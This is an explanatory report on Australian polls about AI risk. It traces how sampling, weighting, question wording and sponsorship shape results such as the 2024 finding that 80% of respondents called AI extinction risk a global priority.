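# Australian public opinion on AI risk and on whether government should make it a priority

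## What Australians have been asked about AI risk, and by whom

Universities, think tanks, pollsters and campaign groups have surveyed Australians about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and some university researchers were asking about the technology by 2020. The university researchers' best-known result comes from the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), run at the University of Queensland. In early 2024, 80% of its national sample agreed that preventing catastrophic risks from advanced AI should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024) announced the result in an article headlined *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*, and argued that the government should do more.

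They may be right, but the 80% alone does not show it. Someone can think that the world should treat AI as seriously as nuclear war and still want the Australian government to spend its next budget on hospitals. Few pollsters have asked Australians directly whether their own government should put AI risk first, high on its list, or merely somewhere on it, so any answer has to combine surveys that measured different things.

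In Australia, a cabinet of senior ministers sets federal policy. The industry department does much of the government's work on AI, including through the AI Safety Institute, which assesses advanced models. Separate regulators oversee particular fields. For example, the Therapeutic Goods Administration decides which medicines and medical devices can be sold.

### The extinction statement

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war predates the Australian survey. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories say that the world should make it a "global priority" to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

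Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signatories at publication. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists professors from Chinese universities, specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia.

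The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short. According to the statement, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct sentence might get them talking and let everyone see how many experts shared the concern.

The statement's brevity also suits pollsters. Respondents can read it in a few seconds and say how far they agree, and researchers in different countries can reuse it word for word. The signatures also let researchers compare the public's answers with the signatories' views. The Queensland team did this, presenting its 80% result as agreement between ordinary Australians and AI experts and technology leaders.

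A statement that rival chief executives, climate scientists and a former head of state can all sign has to leave a lot out. It gives no probability, so one signatory may put the chance of extinction at one in two and another at one in a thousand. It also names no policy, cost or country. "Global priority" could mean a treaty, a research budget or a regular item at summits. Respondents who agree with the statement have compared AI only with pandemics and nuclear war, so their answers don't show how they rank it against rent, wages or waiting times for surgery.

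### Worry, belief, rules and rank

Polls on AI measure four things: how much people worry about AI, whether they believe a catastrophe is likely, which rules they support, and where AI ranks among public concerns. Journalists and campaigners often treat these as the same thing in headlines.

Worry is the easiest attitude to measure, but also the least precise. For the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), the polling firm Talbot Mills Research asked respondents how concerned they were about each of seventeen possible harms, from students cheating on assessments to AI weapons. Respondents didn't have to choose between the harms, so one person could be very concerned about all seventeen. The Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank in Sydney, asked respondents to weigh AI's potential benefits to society against its potential risks and say which were greater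 (Lyons-Jones, *Poll 2026*, 2026). The answers show how people judge AI overall but not which risks they have in mind, so someone worried about their job would give the same answer as someone worried about human survival.

Believing that a catastrophe is likely is different from worrying about it. In *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems* (2023), the Australian polling company Roy Morgan reported a yes-or-no question on whether AI presents "a risk of human extinction in the next two decades". Respondents could truthfully say yes whether they put the chance at 1% or 60%. The SARA team instead asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 50 years, which let people express degrees of likelihood. In *No worries?*, Medcalf, Wilford and colleagues (2026) at the Australian National University (ANU) asked about fifteen threats to Australia,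 including AI-enabled attacks. Respondents judged whether each would happen within five years and, separately, how bad it would be.

People can support AI rules without being worried about AI or thinking a catastrophe is likely, just as they insure houses they do not expect to burn down. The SARA team asked in 2024 about a new government body modelled on the Therapeutic Goods Administration, and about a six-month pause in AI development. In the Minderoo Foundation's *AI* (2025), people chose between strict rules that might slow innovation, a "balanced approach" and minimal rules. Backing a medicines-style regulator is a fairly definite position, while choosing a "balanced approach" excludes only the two extremes and leaves nearly every decision open.

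Of the four, rank is the most relevant to government priorities and the least often measured. Talbot Mills measured it for Minderoo by asking respondents to name, in one word, the key issue facing Australia. They had no list to prompt them, so they named AI only if it came to mind ahead of every other issue. Pollsters call this salience. Medcalf and his team instead had people rate the seriousness of each of fifteen threats. Comparing the ratings shows where AI-enabled attacks stand among security dangers, but not whether people think they matter more than other issues, such as grocery prices. Medcalf and his colleagues caution that policymakers need not treat all these concerns as equivalent.

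SARA also included a ranking question. Respondents picked the top three priorities for the Australian government from a list, but every item on the list was about AI. Their choices therefore show what people want the government to do first *about AI*, not whether they think AI should come before schools or defence.

The 80% agreement with the extinction statement doesn't fit neatly into any of the four measurements. A person who agrees presumably worries a little and thinks the chance of disaster is above zero. But they haven't endorsed any rule, and they have compared AI only with a short list of other global dangers.

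### What counts as AI risk

AI risk here means any harm that AI systems might cause, from a scam call in a cloned voice to mass death. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications, and they point out that writers use the same word for different problems and different words for the same one. Noetel and Graham, who worked on SARA with Saeri, are among the co-authors. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the views of 272 experts, lists discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud as familiar harms. Its emerging harms include overreliance on AI, the use of dangerous capabilities in weapons or cyberattacks, and systems that pursue goals nobody intended.

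Pollsters differ in which AI risks they ask about. The Lowy Institute leaves "potential risks" undefined, and Roy Morgan does the same with "problems". The SARA team listed fourteen negative outcomes in 2024. Medcalf and his colleagues asked only about AI-enabled attacks on Australia, which the ANU Reporter, the university's news service, described as the weaponisation of AI. A respondent worried about losing their job cannot express that in an answer about AI-enabled attacks, so a high score on one survey and a low score on another may not conflict.

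Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of essential systems, such as electricity or food supply, though the exact threshold varies between surveys. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) examines six kinds of catastrophic AI risk that experts often discuss. Two involve misuse, where AI helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or helps them attack computer systems. Two involve people losing control over AI, either suddenly or gradually. The other two are environmental risk and geopolitical risk.

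Extinction risk is the much narrower risk that AI causes the death of every human being. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed fifty million people, that would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive. Someone could think such an attack is fairly likely while still thinking extinction is close to impossible.

Academic writers also often use the word "existential". Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, applies it to risks at least as morally significant as human extinction, which could include a permanent worldwide tyranny that left most people alive. Minderoo's respondents had to agree or disagree that AI is an existential threat to humankind, and it is unknown how many of them had a definition like Burden's in mind.

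The difference also applies to the 80% figure. The extinction statement covers only extinction, but Noetel and colleagues described the result to the public as support for preventing "catastrophic risks", a wider category that people probably find easier to agree about.

### Who asked, and who paid

Organisations with a position on AI helped run, funded or published much of this research. Roy Morgan ran its 2023 poll with the Campaign for AI Safety, an Australian association that wants regulation to prevent human extinction from AI, among other things. The 2024 SARA survey received money from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects in a philanthropic movement that has long counted AI catastrophe among its main concerns. Minderoo, a philanthropic foundation, published a focus-group report with its first survey. According to the report, the findings offered "clear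 opportunities for Minderoo to articulate a role for the government". The Safe AI Campaign published the follow-up survey.

Sponsors influence which questions pollsters ask, though this doesn't make the answers false. The 2023 and 2024 questions about human extinction came from groups and researchers who already took the possibility seriously, while the Lowy Institute and the ANU's National Security College, which study foreign policy and security, included AI in surveys about world affairs. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) repeated the company's earlier extinction question, this time without naming a campaign partner.

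In their second survey, the Queensland researchers switched to asking about trade-offs, such as how long a delay in advanced AI people would accept in return for a lower chance of catastrophe (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). The technical report is dated 26 November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026).

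The survey by the Tech Policy Design Institute, a Canberra think tank that began inside the ANU, focused on trust and regulation. Lagonsin (2026) reported it in *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide*. The government listens to the institute to some degree. In *Australian's attitudes to AI, trust and regulation*, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, thanked its leaders for their work and said the government was looking for partners of that kind.

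The table lists the main surveys in order of fieldwork, the period when pollsters collect answers. Opt-in panels consist of people who signed up to answer online surveys, while probability panels consist of people the pollster recruited at random. A dash marks a detail missing from the published summary.

| Survey | Sponsor or partner | Fieldwork | Sample size | Type of sample | What it measures |
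|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy Morgan | Campaign for AI Safety | 9–11 August 2023 | 1,481, aged 16 and over | Text-message poll, weighted | Worry, belief |
| SARA 2024, University of Queensland and Ready Research (Noetel and colleagues) | Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund | 18 January–5 February 2024 | 1,141 | Opt-in panel with quotas | Worry, belief, rules |
| National Security College, ANU (Medcalf and colleagues) | The college itself | November 2024, July 2025, February 2026 | More than 20,000 in all | "Nationally representative" | Belief; seriousness compared with other security threats |
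| Talbot Mills Research, first survey (Minderoo Foundation) | Minderoo Foundation | 7–11 August 2025 | 2,004 | Online, with quotas and weighting | Worry, belief, rules, rank |
| Roy Morgan, repeat | None named | 2–4 October 2025 | 3,543; 1,413 for some questions | Text-message poll, weighted | Worry, belief |
| SARA 2025, University of Queensland (Noetel) | — | 2025 | 933 | — | Rules; how much risk people accept |
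| Talbot Mills Research, second survey (Safe AI Campaign) | Safe AI Campaign | 20–28 January 2026 | 2,010 | Online, with quotas and weighting | Worry, rules |
| Lowy Institute Poll (Lyons-Jones) | Lowy Institute | 2–15 March 2026 | 2,013 | Probability panel | Worry |
| Tech Policy Design Institute (Lagonsin) | The institute itself | Reported May 2026 | More than 2,300 | "Nationally representative" | Trust, rules |

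Several other studies were smaller or broader. Talbot Mills Research also ran focus groups in 2025 and 2026 and surveyed 1,011 people about data centres, and its *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (2026) reports the results. In late 2025 the ANU, in partnership with Google, surveyed adults about their use of generative AI, which produces text and images, and about how they expected it to be governed. The Lowy Institute first asked its AI question in 2024 and asked it again after the March 2026 poll. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reported the latest result in November, along with findings from the Pew Research Center, an American organisation that polled people in more than 30 countries.

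Minderoo's August 2025 survey is the only one in the table with a question that compares AI with every other national concern. The samples differ as much as the questions do. A "nationally representative" sample may consist of people who volunteered for a panel or people a pollster picked at random.

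## How a poll of Australians is built and how its design affects the answers

To find out what Australians think about AI, a pollster has to decide who counts as an Australian, find a sample of them, write the questions, weight the answers and report the results. A choice at any of these stages can change a percentage by several points. The margin of error published with most polls covers only the random error from surveying a sample instead of everyone, and the other errors are often larger.

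### Who counts

Roy Morgan polled people aged 16 and over. The Lowy Institute polls adults who live in Australia, citizens or not. YouGov's *Short Methodology Statement* (2026) reports that its March 2026 poll for Sky News included only people eligible to vote, which leaves out most migrants who haven't become citizens. It is reasonable to poll either residents or eligible voters about government priorities, because non-citizens also live under Australian AI rules, but only voters can remove a government that neglects AI.

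The Social Research Centre, a company owned by the ANU, interviews members of its Life in Australia panel only in English. *Life in Australia™ methods* (Phillips, Barton and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this also excludes the 3.6% of adults who speak English badly or not at all.

### Opt-in panels and text-message polls

Most Australian surveys draw their samples from opt-in panels. *Results from the 2022 Australian Comparative Study of Survey Methods (ACSSM)* (Pennay, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) reports that panel companies recruit members through billboards, online advertisements, loyalty programs and, in one case, social media influencers, and pay them in points or dollars.

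Pennay and his colleagues asked four of these companies for a "nationally representative" survey of 600 people and left each company to decide what that meant. The companies used quotas, which are target numbers for particular groups. Once a company has enough women over 65, for example, it stops accepting them. Two companies set quotas for age, gender and location, and the other two didn't disclose which traits their quotas covered. Some used soft quotas, which they are allowed to miss, because strict ones cost more. One set its quotas for age and gender separately, so its sample could include the right number of men and the right number of young people but hardly any young men.

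Quotas control how many people of each type take part, but not which ones. A 30-year-old woman in Perth who answers surveys for shopping points counts towards the same quota as one picked at random, though the two may have different views on technology.

For a text-message poll, a company can generate mobile numbers at random and send each a link to an online questionnaire. Nearly every adult has a mobile phone and so has a chance of being selected, but few respond. Pennay and colleagues texted 20,000 numbers and got 599 completed questionnaires, a response rate of 4.0% after allowing for numbers that didn't reach an eligible adult. Roy Morgan's text-message polls may have followed different procedures.

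### Life in Australia

The Lowy Institute uses Life in Australia, the country's only national probability panel, for its annual poll. The panel has roughly 10,250 members. The Social Research Centre has found it steadily harder to persuade people to join. In 2016 it phoned random landline and mobile numbers, and 20% of eligible people agreed to join. In 2019 and 2021 it wrote to random addresses, with recruitment rates of 10.8% and 7.7%. Since 2023 it has relied on text messages, and by 2025 the rate had fallen to 1.4%.

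Members get about $10 for a survey of up to 20 minutes. Those without internet access, or who dislike online forms, answer by telephone, and these interviews make up less than 1% of the total. People recruited by text message have to fill in an online form to join, so the offline members come from the earlier recruitment rounds by phone and mail.

The cumulative response rate accounts for every stage at which people drop out. Phillips and colleagues calculate it by multiplying four rates. At the July 2025 rates, of every 1,000 eligible people the company approaches, about 66 agree to join, 64 complete the joining questionnaire, 33 are still members when a survey starts, and 26 answer it. This gives a cumulative response rate of 2.6%. The Social Research Centre's *Life in Australia™ methods* (2025), a summary for clients, still gives an older figure of around 4.5%, for August 2024. The rate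 also varies between surveys because some members joined in recruitment rounds with higher response rates. The Lowy Institute's *Methodology* (2024) gives 1.2% for that year's poll, and its *2025 Report* (2025) gives 2.6%.

Even at 4.5%, more than 95 of every 100 people approached are missing from the results. How much that matters depends on how far they differ from the people who answered. Before any weighting:

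error from non-response = share who didn't respond × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

If respondents are ten points more worried about AI than non-respondents, a survey overstates worry by about 9.6 points with a 4.5% response rate and by 4 points with a 60% response rate. If the two groups have the same views, the error is zero at any response rate. Pennay and colleagues found that the average error of telephone surveys on seven comparable questions dropped from 3.7 to 2.8 points between 2015 and 2022, even though response rates fell steeply.

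The panel leans further left than the public, as such panels do in other countries. In the October 2023 referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament, Yes voters made up about 30% of all adults, including those who didn't vote or weren't eligible. The panel's standard sampling method, which balances age, gender, education and language, put the share at 43%. When Phillips and colleagues also used past votes to select and weight the sample, the estimate fell to 36%, which was still too high. The Lowy Institute's published list of weighting characteristics doesn't include past vote, so its results on AI could also be skewed if views on AI follow party lines.

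The company knows its panel is short of younger adults, men, people with less education, and non-voters. In late 2025 it tried to reach them by sending staff to knock on doors, a trial described in *Using knock-to-nudge methods for recruitment to a probability-based online panel* (Phillips, Lethborg and colleagues, 2026). The staff visited 554 addresses and recruited 37 people. The response rate of 9.5% was far better than for text messages, but each recruit would have cost about ten times as much, and the company ruled the method out for its 2026 recruitment. It has little room to spend more because clients compare its prices with those of opt-in panels.

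### How much difference the sample makes

In late 2022 Pennay and colleagues used the same questionnaire in eight surveys and compared the answers with benchmarks, trusted figures from sources such as official statistics. The table lists the surveys from most to least accurate. Average error is the typical gap, in percentage points, between a survey's weighted results and the benchmarks on thirteen questions about topics such as smoking, health, trust and voting. The last column covers one of those questions, which asked whether multiculturalism is good for society.

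| Survey | People | Average error | Error on multiculturalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life in Australia, standard | 582 | 5.6 | 8.6 |
| Telephone, random mobile numbers | 803 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| Opt-in panel 3 | 891 | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| Opt-in panel 2 | 852 | 6.4 | 13.9 |
| Opt-in panel 4 | 853 | 6.6 | 10.7 |
| Life in Australia, video interview | 600 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| Text message, random mobile numbers | 599 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
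| Opt-in panel 1 | 850 | 8.1 | 11.4 |

Random selection improved accuracy less than its reputation suggests. The best opt-in panel came within a point of Life in Australia's accuracy, and three of the four opt-in panels were more accurate than the text-message survey. On the questions common to both years, Life in Australia's lead in accuracy over the average of three opt-in panels fell from 2.0 points in 2015 to 0.9 points in 2022. The Social Research Centre paid for most of the study. It owns Life in Australia, so it had no obvious reason to favour its cheaper competitors.

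On the multiculturalism question, however, every opt-in panel missed the benchmark by more than ten points, while every random sample missed it by less than nine. Of the thirteen questions, this one is probably the most like a typical AI question, because respondents judge a statement about society instead of reporting a fact about themselves. One question is limited evidence, but it is a reason to be more careful with opt-in results on attitudes than the averages suggest.

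Pollsters have no benchmark for opinion on AI risk, whereas they can check their estimates of votes against election results and their estimates of education levels against census data. Nobody has counted how many Australians really think AI risk should be a global priority.

### The margin of error

Two random samples from the same population will give slightly different results. The margin of error describes how far they usually stray from the true figure:

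margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share who gave an answer, n is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. If a pollster drew many random samples, about 95 in 100 would land within the margin. For 80% of 1,141 people, the size of the 2024 SARA sample:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,141) = 0.023, or about 2.3 points

The range therefore runs from 77.7% to 82.3%. The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a pollster has to question four times as many people to halve it.

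The margin of error formula only works if participants were chosen at random. In an opt-in panel, people who never saw the advertisement or didn't join had no chance of selection, and nobody can calculate the chances of those who did join. A larger sample from the same panel shrinks the calculated margin but doesn't reduce any difference between the panel's members and the public. A random sample of 850 people has a margin of at most 3.4 points, yet all four opt-in panels missed the multiculturalism benchmark by at least three times that. Pennay and colleagues add that single-digit response rates also undermine the theory behind the formula for random samples.

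### Weighting

Few samples match the population, so pollsters count some respondents more than others. Suppose a sample of 100 has 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates, in a country where 40% of adults are graduates. The pollster gives each graduate a weight of 0.5 and each non-graduate a weight of 3. The graduates now count as 40 people and the non-graduates as 60, which matches the population.

The price is a less stable result. Twenty people now supply 60% of the answer, so a few unusual non-graduates can shift it a long way. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, which is the size of an unweighted random sample that would be equally precise:

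effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

In the example, the weights add up to 100 and their squares add up to 200, so the effective sample size is 100² ÷ 200 = 50. The poll of 100 people is therefore only as precise as an unweighted poll of 50.

Weighting can make a poll much less precise. YouGov weighted its March 2026 sample of 1,425 people by age, gender, education, region, household income and two past votes. This reduced the effective sample size to 899 and raised the margin of error from 2.6 to 3.3 percentage points. YouGov's *Short Methodology Statement* for a poll in early 2025 lists 40,689 respondents and an effective sample of 8,732. If a sample of 1,141 lost precision at the same rate as the March 2026 poll, the margin of error around a result of 80% would grow from 2.3 to about 2.9 points.

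The Lowy Institute reports the loss of precision as a design effect, the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance. Its March 2026 poll of 2,013 people had a margin of error of 2.2 points and a design effect of 1.13 (Lowy Institute, 2026). Multiplying the margin by the square root of 1.13 raises it to 2.3 points, so weighting and sample design reduced the poll's precision only slightly.

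### Multilevel regression with poststratification

Simple weighting gets harder as the pollster adds characteristics. Eight states and territories, six age groups, two sexes and four levels of education make 384 groups. A sample of 1,141 has an average of about three people per group, and some groups have none. Multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP) is a way around this problem.

The pollster starts with the regression, a statistical model of how answers vary with characteristics such as age, education and place. "Multilevel" means that the model combines each small group's own answers with the pattern among similar people. A sample might contain only three young male non-graduates from Tasmania, all of whom agree with a statement. Three people are too few to show that all such men agree, so the model also uses the answers of other young men, other non-graduates and other Tasmanians.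 If those answers suggest 80% agreement, and the model gives that prediction as much weight as 27 respondents, the estimate for the group is (3 × 100% + 27 × 80%) ÷ 30 = 82%. In a real model, the data determine this weight.

In poststratification, the pollster multiplies the estimate for each kind of person by that group's share of the population in the census, then sums the results.

An example with only two groups shows the effect. In a sample that is 70% graduates, 75% of the graduates and 85% of the non-graduates agree with a statement. The raw result is:

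(0.70 × 75%) + (0.30 × 85%) = 78%

According to the census, graduates are 30% of the population and non-graduates 70%. With those shares the estimate becomes:

(0.30 × 75%) + (0.70 × 85%) = 82%

No respondent changed their mind. The raw figure was too low because it had too many graduates, who agreed less often.

YouGov has used MRP in Australia, including in a July 2025 policy poll for the Blueprint Institute, a think tank. YouGov's *Short Methodology Statement* (2025) for that poll lists 5,007 respondents and an effective sample of 2,922.

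MRP can correct only for traits that the pollster has measured in the sample and knows for the whole population. The census counts graduates but doesn't record who is interested in technology. Suppose the panel in the example attracts technology enthusiasts who have read a lot about AI going wrong, and only 75% of non-graduates outside the panel agree. The true figure is then 75%, but MRP still produces 82% because the only non-graduates in the data are enthusiasts. The error could just as easily go the other way if enthusiasts were more relaxed about AI than everyone else.

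Rethink Priorities, an American non-profit research group, checked for this kind of problem in a June 2023 survey of 2,407 people in the United States, all from an opt-in pool. It compared its MRP results with results weighted by how often people use the internet, and found little or no difference. This is some evidence that having too many heavy internet users in the sample didn't distort the results much. The comparison can't show how people who are rarely online would have answered, because none of them were in the sample.

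### Agreeing with a statement

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, out of politeness, haste or lack of a firm view. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, or agreement bias. In an American experiment by the Pew Research Center, 55% agreed that military strength is the best way to ensure peace, but only 33% chose that view when diplomacy was offered as the alternative. Agreement bias may not explain the whole 22-point gap, because naming diplomacy also reminds people of that option. Either way, the 55% figure is a poor guide to how many people would choose military strength over an alternative.

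The extinction statement is open to the same problem, and Rethink Priorities tested part of it in June 2023. It asked the same Americans how far they agreed with the statement and how far they supported it, in random order. The results were close, with 59% agreeing and 26% disagreeing, compared with 58% supporting the statement and 22% opposing it. The result therefore doesn't depend on the word "agree". But people who like to say yes can do so in both formats. To measure agreement bias, Rethink Priorities would have had to give some respondents an opposing statement, such as that extinction risk from AI is a distraction from more urgent problems.

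An older American survey comes a little closer. *Appendix B*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, gives the full questionnaire and results for 2,000 people. The researchers randomly assigned each person to be asked whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" require careful management. Agreement was 84%, 82% and 82%, respectively. Respondents may have felt the same about all three, or they may have been agreeing that careful management is a good thing. Hardly anyone would disagree with that, so the high agreement doesn't show whether the public is worried.

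People who disagree with a statement may also be rejecting different parts of it. Rethink Priorities asked Americans why they disagreed with the extinction statement, and 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction (*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*). Others accepted some of the risk and disputed only its priority, saying that AI might become a threat later but that other dangers were more pressing now.

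### Forced choices and "don't know"

Making respondents choose between two views keeps them from simply agreeing with a single statement. But in the Lowy Institute's poll, which uses this format, people who think AI's risks and benefits are about equal have to pick a side, and the published result doesn't distinguish their answers from firmly held views.

Adding a middle option can greatly change a poll's results. In January 2023 Monmouth University found that 9% of US adults expected AI to do more good than harm, 41% expected more harm than good and 46% expected equal amounts. Three months later Rethink Priorities offered finer gradations of good and harm and found 48% expecting more good, 31% more harm and 19% an even balance. Opinion is unlikely to have shifted that much in three months. But the samples also differed, and Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves,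 so the answer options don't explain the whole difference.

A "don't know" option matters most on unfamiliar subjects. GovAI offered one, and 11% chose it when asked whether AI should be managed carefully. When asked how bad the harmful consequences of AI would be, 15% said they didn't know, compared with 10% for weapons of mass destruction. Pollsters can hide this uncertainty by leaving these people out of the percentages. On careful management, that would raise agreement from 84% to 95% even though no more people agreed. If the option isn't offered, the same people are pushed to guess, and on an agree/disagree question, agreement bias makes them more likely to guess "agree".

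### What people read before they answer

Earlier questions can affect answers to later ones. Someone who has just rated a dozen AI disasters may find a question about extinction less far-fetched than someone who is asked it first. Pollsters therefore randomise the order, as Rethink Priorities did with its two versions of the extinction statement. This spreads the effect evenly across both versions, but readers can't tell how large the effect is unless the researchers also publish results for each order. When the Social Research Centre has to run two surveys on similar topics at the same time, it makes sure that no panel member sees both.

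The term a poll uses can affect the answers. GovAI showed random groups the same list of technologies and asked each group which ones used a particular thing: AI, automation, machine learning or robotics. Of those asked about AI, 36% thought Google Search used it, compared with 52% of those asked about automation. If a poll doesn't define AI, respondents supply their own meaning, but a definition may tilt their answers. GovAI gave a definition followed by five examples drawn at random from a list of fourteen, most of them helpful or harmless, such as blocking spam and diagnosing skin cancer. After reading them, 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. Examples about scams and autonomous weapons would probably have produced less support.

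The time limit in a question also affects the answers. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked the same Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years and within 50 years. It found that 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. YouGov had asked Americans a similar question with no time limit, and 44% called extinction very or somewhat likely. Roy Morgan's two-decade question and SARA's 50-year question would therefore give different results even if their respondents held the same views.

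In polls about AI risk, mentioning experts is the kind of information most likely to affect answers, because much of the public argument rests on which experts have signed which statements. In spring 2023 more than a thousand technology leaders and researchers signed an open letter calling for a pause in some AI development. YouGov asked Americans about a pause in three wordings, one of which mentioned the number of signatories, and found 58–61% in favour and 19–23% against. Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" technology leaders had signed, added that others disagreed, and found 51% in favour and 25% against.

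Some or all of the seven-to-ten-point gap may be unrelated to the mention of the thousand names, because the two organisations used different samples. One of YouGov's wordings also included a short opposing argument, and support there was still 60%. On a third question, about regulating AI in the way the United States regulates medicines, Rethink Priorities found 70% support where Monmouth had found 55% with very similar wording, so not every difference between polls should be attributed to wording.

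All these tests took place in the United States, most of them in 2023 or earlier, when far fewer people had used AI. Australians in 2026 may be harder to sway because they know the technology better. The effects would probably run in the same direction in Australia, but their sizes may differ.

### Reporting, and a checklist for new polls

After Australian pollsters got the 2019 federal election wrong, some of them formed the Australian Polling Council. Its code requires members to disclose 19 items about their methods, including the exact wording of the questions, according to Research Live's *Code of conduct published for Australian political polling*. Members also have to release a short and a long methodology statement with any poll meant for the public (Australian Polling Council, 2021). Universities and campaign groups that run their own surveys have to follow the code only if they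 join the council or hire a member. The American Association for Public Opinion Research has a similar code and requires its members to tell sponsors about the disclosure standards when a study is for public release (AAPOR, 2026).

Disclosure lets outsiders argue about a survey on its merits. When the research group AI Impacts polled 2,778 AI researchers, half put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed the danger was real. Other critics objected to the survey's funding from effective altruist donors. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is worth knowing whether most researchers share the concern, and that she had written one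 of the best pieces on the case against it. Readers can judge Dietterich's objection by reading the questions, but they have less to check when judging the complaint about funding.

The Australian Polling Council's *FAQ for journalists* lists the minimum a news story about a poll should report: who ran the poll, who paid for it, how many people took part, how and when they answered, and which population they represent. The following questions go somewhat further.

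- Who paid for the poll, and do they campaign on AI? If so, read the questions before the results.
- Has the pollster published the whole questionnaire, with any introduction, definitions and answer options, in the order respondents saw them? A press release that quotes one question may leave out the ten before it.
- Did people volunteer for the panel, or did the pollster select them at random? For a probability panel, look up the cumulative response rate.
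- Which traits did the pollster weight by, and what was the effective sample size? Education and past vote are worth looking for.
- Does the margin of error come from the effective sample or from the raw number of people? For an opt-in panel, treat it as the least the error could be.
- Did respondents agree with a single statement, or did they choose between alternatives?
- Could they say "don't know" or take a middle position, and did the pollster count those people in the percentages?
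- How many felt strongly? In GovAI's survey, the 84% who agreed about managing AI carefully included 31% who only tended to agree.
- If the pollster reports a change over time, were the wording, the answer options and the type of sample the same on both occasions?

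## The 2024 survey behind the 80% figure

The 2024 SARA survey does well on much of that checklist. The researchers named their funder, panel company, dates, quotas and statistical model, and published a technical report alongside their articles for the public. The doubts are mostly about the questions they asked and how they and others later described the answers.

### How the team ran the survey

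The University of Queensland and Ready Research, a research group, ran the survey, and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund funded it. Michael Noetel, then a senior lecturer in psychology at the university, worked on it with Alexander Saeri, a research project manager, and Jess Graham, a research officer. They wanted to produce "evidence for action" that would help governments and companies make AI safer. Noetel estimated that the work took three people about two weeks full-time.

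Between 18 January and 5 February 2024, 1,141 adults living in Australia completed the questionnaire online. They all came from an opt-in panel run by a company called the Online Research Unit. The team set quotas for gender, age group and state or territory, then used multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) to adjust the results to the 2021 census. The model included education, which the quotas had left out, but not past votes or interest in technology.

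The table gives the main results. The last column shows the margin of error, in percentage points, for a random sample of 1,141 people. The margin for an opt-in panel is at least that large.

| What respondents said | Share | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | 80% | 2.3 |
| Australia should have a new government body to regulate AI | 86% | 2.0 |
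| They would support a six-month pause in AI development | About two-thirds | 2.7 |
| AI is at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years | About one in three | 2.7 |
| They support the development of AI | Four in ten | 2.8 |
| They oppose the development of AI | Three in ten | 2.7 |
| AI will do more good than harm | Four in ten | 2.8 |
| AI will do more harm than good | Four in ten | 2.8 |

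Where the team rounded to the nearest tenth, rounding creates more uncertainty than sampling does. "Four in ten" could mean 35% to 45%, and "three in ten" could mean 25% to 35%. Supporters of AI development might therefore outnumber opponents by anywhere from almost zero to almost 20 points.

### What the 80% agreed with

The Queensland team closely followed the wording of the extinction statement when it summarised its results for policymakers. That statement places extinction risk from AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war.

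In their article for general readers, Noetel and colleagues changed the survey's wording in two ways. They wrote about "catastrophic risks" instead of extinction, which probably makes the claim easier to accept because the category is wider. They also put those risks "on par with" pandemics and nuclear war instead of "alongside" them, which makes the claim harder to accept because only "on par" implies equal importance. Support for the article's version could therefore be higher or lower than 80%.

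When Startup Daily republished the researchers' article, an editor changed the meaning further by giving it the headline *80% of Australians are worried about AI posing an ‘existential risk’*. The question behind the 80% was about global priorities, not worry. Most people would presumably agree that preventing nuclear war should be a global priority, including many who hardly ever think about it. The team measured concern separately, by asking about particular harms.

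Agreement with the extinction statement varies widely among the groups of Americans polled. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of people who attended an event at Harvard University, compiles some of the results. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the statement. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. Of the 89 attendees who answered both before and after the event, 93% agreed beforehand and 96% afterwards.

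Agreement ranged from 40% in one group to 93% in another, which is some evidence that people don't automatically agree with a statement that sounds this worthy. But Harvard students aren't typical, and may be more willing than most people to disagree with a survey question.

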